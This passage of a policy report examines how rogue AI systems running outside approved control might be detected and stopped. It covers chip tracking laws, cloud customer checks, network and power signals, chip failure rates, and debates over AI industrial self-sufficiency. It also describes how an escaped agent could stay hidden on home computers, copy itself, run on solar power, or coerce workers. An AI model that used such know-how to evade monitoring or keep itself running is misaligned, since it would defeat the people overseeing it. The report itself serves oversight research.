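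As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip "before it is exported", according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts checks with a landmark server, but also periodic on-site audits or certification by an American company that it still controls all of its chips. Eastland describes the version in the defence package as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Some exported chips may therefore never report their location electronically, and the government would learn that one was missing only at the next audit.

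Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is weaker now that Nvidia plans to make customers use its own tracking software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that landmark checks protect privacy and would let BIS use its small staff more efficiently. The security worry seems more serious for features that control a chip than for a signed reply to a timing signal, though either could cause trouble if badly written.

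The Townhall piece also mentions Huawei's chips, which no American rule would track. The company shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

### Identifying cloud customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could apparently rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

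Under the November rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo. To show that they did not know, suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

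The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 94 eight-chip servers, and more than four times the 160 H100s that Wijk assumed for a model with 10 trillion parameters. An AI system could run many copies of any model discussed so far without coming near the threshold. The restriction also depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, regardless of whether a person or an AI system is doing the work.

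The rule may still help indirectly by making identity checks routine for large rentals, because data centre operators cannot tell whether a customer belongs to a restricted company without identifying the customer. Governments could then lower the threshold or extend the checks to every customer who rents a whole server. They would have to decide whether the extra safety justified the paperwork for ordinary businesses.

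The legal basis for the customer checks is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. If a court ruled that BIS lacked the power, it might strike down the checks.

### Shutting down a server

The hard part of stopping an unapproved AI system is finding out that it is running and on which server. An operator who knows this can end the rental or cut the power within minutes. Doing so requires no new technology, and cloud contracts normally allow it.

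Governments can pressure operators by threatening to cut off their future chip supplies. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips. A similar threat could make operators act on warnings about AI systems, but the November rule does not use the threat for that purpose.

Some researchers want to build a remote off switch into chips. Kellerman describes this as a fast-growing area of research. The Chip Security Act would not require one, but it directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A remote off switch would be the only measure here that could stop a chip without the cooperation of whoever had it. For the same reason, foreign buyers might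 refuse it, and a hostile government or criminal who gained control of it could do enormous damage.

### Looking for signs from outside

People without access to a data centre's records might still notice an unapproved system. A June 2026 paper by Bollinger and colleagues draws on earlier research and 14 interviews to list 12 signs outsiders could look for. Several concern infrastructure. Investigators could search public records of internet addresses and security certificates for signs that a system is copying itself to new machines. They could also compile a list of AI agents' habits, such as a preference for certain domain names or cloud providers, and check suspicious servers against it.

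The paper gives the most weight to network traffic. One interviewee said that a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and sometimes 72 or more, and the paper concludes that only a few companies can provide that hardware. An agent on a small machine would have to send its requests to one of those companies, and anyone monitoring the connections could see the requests. The interviewee called monitoring this traffic the most reliable detection strategy available today.

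The argument is sound for agents that use the best closed models through an API, but much weaker for open-weight models, since some capable ones run on a desktop or gaming computer. The 2026 test results for small models seem to contradict another interviewee's claim that models on consumer hardware are "really not that smart". Bollinger and colleagues themselves estimate that an agent running its own model would show almost no signs visible from outside.

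They did not test any of the infrastructure signals, and knew of no confirmed incident to test them on. The method with the best record uses public conversations instead. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched 183,000 conversations that users had shared online between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible cases of AI systems scheming or deceiving people. This shows that public information can reveal bad behaviour by systems that people use openly, but a system running alone on a hidden server would have no users to share its conversations.

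False alarms would be a serious problem for any automatic search. An interviewee with a background in security said of past efforts to flag unusual behaviour, "we never really succeeded at that". Nvidia sold enough H100s and H200s in 2024 to fill 330,000 servers. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to check 3,300 legitimate servers, perhaps to find a handful of unapproved systems.

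### Electricity and network traffic

A server with eight accelerators that draws 16 kilowatts uses enough electricity in a day to charge a typical electric car more than six times. That would be very conspicuous in an ordinary house, but much less so in a workshop or small factory. A gaming computer that draws 600 watts uses only enough to charge the same car once every four days. An electricity company could see this use on a smart meter but could hardly distinguish it from the use of a heater or from frequent gaming.

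Power use is therefore most informative about large sites. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could reveal a site with far more chips than it had declared, but not one unapproved customer among hundreds, because a busy server uses about the same amount of power whoever is using it.

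An agent's network traffic depends mostly on where its model runs. A highly active agent produces five million tokens of text a day, which is about 20 megabytes, less than a minute of high-definition video. If the model ran on a home computer, the computer would send and receive little more than that text and the websites the agent visited. An agent that used an API would stand out more. If each request contained 88,000 tokens and each answer 413, as in the typical AgentX request, the agent would need about 12,000 requests a day to produce the same output. Sending the whole text each time would use roughly 4 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it going to one provider's addresses.

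Model weights can also be large enough for a developer to notice them leaving its network. The compressed file of Mistral Large 4, for example, is 610 gigabytes. A 15-gigabyte download to a home computer looks like a video game. A data-centre operator has good monitoring tools, but thousands of its customers do similar work. An AI system would be more unusual on a home computer, but nobody monitors those closely enough to notice it.

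### Chips that buyers already have

The main objection to tracking is that it comes too late. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips before export, so it would not cover the millions already abroad, or the 72% of computing power that Epoch AI places in the United States. The data-centre rule can cover installed chips by requiring a new licence when their use changes, but only for restricted customers. Neither measure does much about gaming computers already in people's homes.

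Supporters can reply that old chips will soon be a small part of the total. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and keeps its original 180-day deadline, tracking would start in mid-2027. The table is based on that date and on the generous assumption that tracking then covers every new AI chip in the world. It extends the earlier projections of the world stock and ignores retired chips.

| Growth in chip sales | Stock at the end of 2028 | Share sold before mid-2027 |
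|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 562 million H100e | 17% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 306 million | 25% |
| 2.5-fold a year until mid-2027, then none | 173 million | 45% |

The reply is right about shares if sales keep growing quickly. At the middle rate, untracked chips would fall from 100% of the stock to 25% in 18 months. But that requires tracking every new chip. If tracking covered only the 28% of new computing power that ends up outside the United States, about 79% of the world stock would still be untracked at the end of 2028. Even that estimate is optimistic, because China makes some of the chips in that 28% itself.

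For someone worried about a few surviving copies, the number of chips also matters more than the share. At the middle rate, buyers would have 78 million H100e by mid-2027, and later sales would not remove any of them. If AI chips last three to six years, many would still work in 2030. Their owners could also run better models on them every year. An eight-H100 server from 2023 can now hold the compressed version of Mistral Large 4, a far more capable model than any open-weight model available that year.

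Old chips become less important for competition, since an AI system limited to them would fall further behind the leading companies, but that is little reason to expect the system to run out of hardware to run on.

### Testing whether tracking works

An audit could replace the smuggling estimates with a direct measurement. BIS or Nvidia would choose 1,000 chips at random from those sold abroad since 2024 and give each owner 30 days to prove where the chip was. If 50 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between 4% and 7%, a much narrower range than existing estimates. A separate sample of chips that had changed hands at least once would show whether records survive a resale.

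Finding chips is only part of the task, so the detection methods need their own test. With the hosts' permission, a team could install harmless AI agents on rented servers, small-office machines and home computers. Investigators would then search for the agents without knowing how many there were or where. The test would measure the share of agents they found, how many innocent owners they investigated, and how long each agent ran before it was shut down. If they found most of the agents on rented servers within days but almost none on home computers, tracking would limit systems that need large models but do little to limit those that can manage with small ones.

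## Whether AI systems could keep hardware working without human industry

Chips that nobody tracks still wear out, and at present only human industry can replace them. How long an AI system could run without new parts would depend on how quickly its existing chips fail.

### How fast a fixed stock of chips shrinks

The best-known public failure records come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Something unexpected interrupted the work 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The share of chips still working would then be

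**share working = 0.91^years**

which gives 62% after five years and 39% after ten.

The 9% is an assumption, because Meta counted interruptions, not dead chips, and a GPU that stops a training run may work again after a reset. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight chips, the same two kinds of fault affected about 3% of the chips per year. The 3% may be too low, because Meta also recorded many faults in the connections inside its servers, some of which involved the GPUs.

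Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate of one failure per 50,000 hours (about six years) of use. This rate is based on the Llama 3 data but includes all 419 interruptions, even those from software bugs and maintenance, so it greatly overstates how often chips die.

A longer record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs nearest the cold air still worked, compared with over 60% of those at the top of the same section.

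| Basis for the estimate | Chips lost per year | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, coolest positions | 1.7% | 92% | 84% |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 3% | 86% | 74% |
| Llama 3, GPU and memory faults | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| Llama 3, all interruptions | 16% | 42% | 17% |

The last column is an extrapolation, since no H100 has been in use for even five years. The table is also based on a constant failure rate. Epoch AI notes that new hardware tends to fail more often because of manufacturing and installation faults, and old hardware probably fails more often as it wears out.

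Disputes about the lifespan of AI chips are mostly about how long a chip earns enough to justify its electricity and space, and a chip can still run a model after that point. Goedecke pointed out that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full load, and traced the claim that AI chips last three years at most to an investor's Twitter post quoting an anonymous Google employee. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives a useful life of one to three years, partly because chips become obsolete so quickly. The investor Michael Burry has accused AI companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years (Fortune, 2025).

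The surviving chips also have to be in usable groups. If 9% of chips failed each year and nobody moved chips between servers, only 2% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working after five years, but 86% would have at least four. Four B300s can hold the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4, so most B300 servers could still host that model, provided they kept running with dead chips inside. A server with eight H100s would need all eight chips to hold it.

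Better software could make up for some of the losses. Cotra suggests that AI systems left on their own might at first distil themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. If the memory each copy needed fell by 9% a year, a stock that lost 9% of its chips a year could keep running the same number of copies until the models could shrink no further.

### Training runs and lighter use

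A server that runs a model by itself is interrupted far less often than a large training run, which needs all its chips to work at the same time. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and with conventional methods each one can stop the whole job for ten minutes. Faults elsewhere don't affect a standalone server, so at Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would run for about 14 months between interruptions. However, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that the rate on one Meta research cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day within a year. At the higher rate, a server would run for only two months between interruptions.

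Lighter use may also put less strain on the chips. When a model writes text for one user, the arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives from memory, so the chip should run cooler than in training. But irregular work makes a chip heat up and cool down repeatedly, which strains its connections. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a University of Illinois system whose A100s were busy about half the time. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, or all but about 44 hours a year per server. This shows that moderately used servers can be reliable when engineers maintain them, but not how long their chips last.

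Without engineers, small faults can go unfixed for a long time. One memory error on Delta lasted 17 days because no monitoring system alerted anyone to reset the GPU. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. A chip that miscalculates without crashing would be a particular problem for an AI system running on it, because the system would be using the faulty chip to look for the fault. Meta finds servers with such faults by running identical training on several servers and comparing the results. An AI system with a second server could make a similar comparison.

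### What fails before the chips

Delta had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, and GPU errors caused none of them. Network problems caused three, file storage two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. In the Llama 3 run, network switches and cables caused 35 interruptions and power supplies only three. But these sites had technicians, and large servers usually have backup power supplies, so the records probably understate how often such parts would stop an unattended machine.

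Automation handled all but three of the interruptions to Llama 3's training without significant help from people. It restarted jobs and avoided faulty machines, which works only while there are healthy machines left. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would need 480 spare servers if 20 servers failed per hour and each replacement took a day. If nobody repaired or replaced servers, those spares would run out in a day, though some of the failed machines would need only a restart.

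Many repairs that are easy for a technician, such as replacing a fan, cleaning a filter or fixing a coolant leak, are impossible for an AI system that cannot handle physical objects. Keeping people out can reduce the number of repairs needed. Microsoft left 864 ordinary servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled cylinder on the seabed off Scotland for two years and reported that they failed an eighth as often as similar servers on land. However, AI servers run much hotter, and the cylinder depended on power cables from the shore.

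Electricity would probably fail first. Most power grids would collapse within days if nobody ran them, while the chips would still work for years. A single machine could avoid this problem with solar panels. A 16-kilowatt server would need about 110 kilowatts of panels if they averaged 15% of their rated output, along with batteries for several hundred kilowatt-hours. A 600-watt gaming computer would need about 4 kilowatts of panels, which fit on the roof of a house. The batteries and power electronics might last about ten years. A small model could therefore keep running for years without human industry on equipment that already exists, but it couldn't make new hardware.

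### What replacing one accelerator takes

Hundreds or thousands of engineers use specialised software to design and test an accelerator. A factory then builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, workers and machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive chemicals, project a pattern onto it, etch away material and add more. Fabrication takes about a thousand steps and several months.

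The machines that project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers are the hardest part of the chip supply chain to replace. ASML's most advanced machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce extreme ultraviolet light, which mirrors focus onto the wafer. Each machine has over 100,000 parts, many from suppliers with no close competitor.

| Stage | Main firms | Human work |
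|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia; Google with Broadcom; Synopsys and Cadence for the software | Planning the circuits, finding errors in early samples |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers | Building, aligning and servicing the machines |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Adjusting processes, tracing defects, repairing tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Much the same, plus stacking and testing memory chips |
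| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Keeping the joining equipment accurate, inspecting the results |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Fitting boards, cables and cooling |
| Electricity | Many power companies | Supplying fuel, repairing plants, lines and transformers |

Each of these firms relies on others for pure silicon, gases, chemicals, spare parts and transport. No small version of this supply chain exists for making a few replacement chips a year, because a factory needs nearly all of its equipment and suppliers to produce even one chip.

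AI systems could use older chips, though. TSMC made Nvidia's 2020 A100 without extreme ultraviolet machines, and eight 80-gigabyte A100s can hold the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4. An automated industry that made chips like these could avoid the most difficult machine in the supply chain, but it would still need older lithography machines, memory factories and most of the other suppliers.

Written instructions would not be enough to run the chain either. In his published conversation with Cotra, Lee said the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that may not be in any manual, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular defect.

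Cotra answered that companies would train AI systems on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable. This requires companies to record what their workers do, which they can start long before robots are good enough to do the work. Cotra also answered that more intelligent systems could work out what was missing by experiment. This could be slow even for a brilliant system, because a trial batch of wafers takes months to finish.

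### Whether this dependence restrains AI systems

An AI system that has the goal of continuing to run has a reason not to harm or alarm the people who make its chips and electricity. Power workers have much more leverage than chip makers, because the system could lose its electricity within days if they stopped work, but would still have 62% of its chips five years after chip production stopped, even at the 9% failure rate. A system whose plans took a year or two to complete would have little reason to keep the chip factories running.

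An AI system can also buy what it needs. The price of a chip covers the work of everyone in its supply chain, so the buyer doesn't have to persuade any of them to help. An eight-chip server that loses 9% of its chips a year needs about 0.7 replacements annually, which would cost about $31,000 at the B300's 2025 price of $43,000 per chip. That is much less than the cost of renting such a server. Old chips would be cheaper, but Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a buyer also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to run them.

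An AI system can keep running by buying parts only as long as human industry makes them. A system in conflict with people in general would need workers it could control. Cotra thinks AI systems might get part of the way to self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret.

Coercing workers would be harder in chip making than in simpler work. An AI system could direct an unskilled worker through an earpiece only if it knew what an experienced engineer knows. A reluctant engineer could spoil months of production in ways that are hard to detect. Robots would remove both problems if they could do the work.

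### Forecasts of an automated industry

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years. This population would include the machines as well as the software. It would not count as self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations, even if an AI system was able to run them all. It would also have to last, by adapting to changes in its environment, finding new materials when old ones ran out and guarding against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

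The forecast therefore depends on companies adopting the technology quickly once it works. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she thinks they could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. Her argument is convincing for AI developers and chip designers, but less so for mines, chemical plants and power grids, which have many owners, strict safety rules and equipment that lasts for decades.

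Lee, whose median estimate is 50 years, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think that prototype exists yet. He also thinks some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger, may require a completely different technology. Cotra agrees that such a technology might matter, but sees it as a possible shortcut. Very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny machines that copy themselves, which would make much of today's supply chain unnecessary. No such machines exist, so the date depends mostly on how much faster one expects superhuman AI to make discoveries.

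AI Frontiers estimated that physical output would double about once a year in a fully automated economy, compared with once every few decades now. The estimate uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others. It starts from full automation, so it can't show when the last human jobs would disappear.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe three phases of industrial change. AI systems first direct human workers, then machines build more machines without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set. Industry could grow very quickly in the first phase while AI systems still depended on people, so rapid growth alone would not be evidence of independence.

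AI systems could become independent of human industry while their factories were still slow and wasteful, as long as the factories could replace their own parts. This could happen well before the stage Ajeya Cotra describes, at which human help would be worse than useless for any physical goal, from mining ore to launching a rocket.

### What robots can do now

Factories already use millions of robots, most of which repeat a narrow task in a fixed place. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots that build other robots can run for weeks without workers. But people still install the machines, supply parts and materials, and deal with unusual breakdowns. Lee expects this division of work to continue for a long time, because a simple robot that does 90% of a job is often cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can do the rest, such as bringing it parts.

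A factory can be highly automated and still depend on people. If machines handled 99% of a thousand-step process by themselves, people would still have to do ten steps, and the factory would produce nothing without those steps.

Humanoid robots could in principle fill such gaps, since they can use tools and buildings designed for people. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but agrees that they aren't very useful yet. Lee says their hands have far fewer touch sensors than human hands and have trouble gripping an object without crushing it, and that the robots can run for only a short time on one charge.

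Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double production every year. If the robots never wore out, there would be 20 million after 11 years, which is at the low end of Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now sustain AI systems. If each robot lasted one year, reaching that number would take 12 years. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, it would take about 18. Even very poor durability would therefore add only about seven years, as long as production kept doubling. Lee objects that it wouldn't, because few businesses would buy robots that broke down so often.

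### Signs that industrial independence is near

The most direct measure of AI systems' independence would be the number of people they still need. Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, record what people and machines do at each, and track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. If the number needed fell from tens of millions to one million, that would be an important warning even if full independence was still far away.

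Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and how capable they are. Cotra also wants to see a graph of improvements in robotic hands and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the main obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. Lee cares more about price and ease of repair. Cheap, reliable robots would change his mind even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

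Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised robots. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the production chain as progress, while Lee thinks specialised machines could spread everywhere and still leave people with the last 1% of the work. The best evidence would come from factories that ran without anyone inside. If a chip factory made good wafers this way for six months, including after breakdowns its robots had never seen before, that would largely answer Lee's point about unwritten knowledge.

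Data centres will probably be able to run without human maintenance before chip factories can, since replacing a server is much easier than repairing a lithography machine. An operator could test this by locking a data centre for a year with spare parts and a few robots inside, then counting how many servers still worked. If nearly all of them did, the operator would also need to check who had repaired the robots. Robots that can repair each other only with parts from a human factory will stop working when the parts run out.
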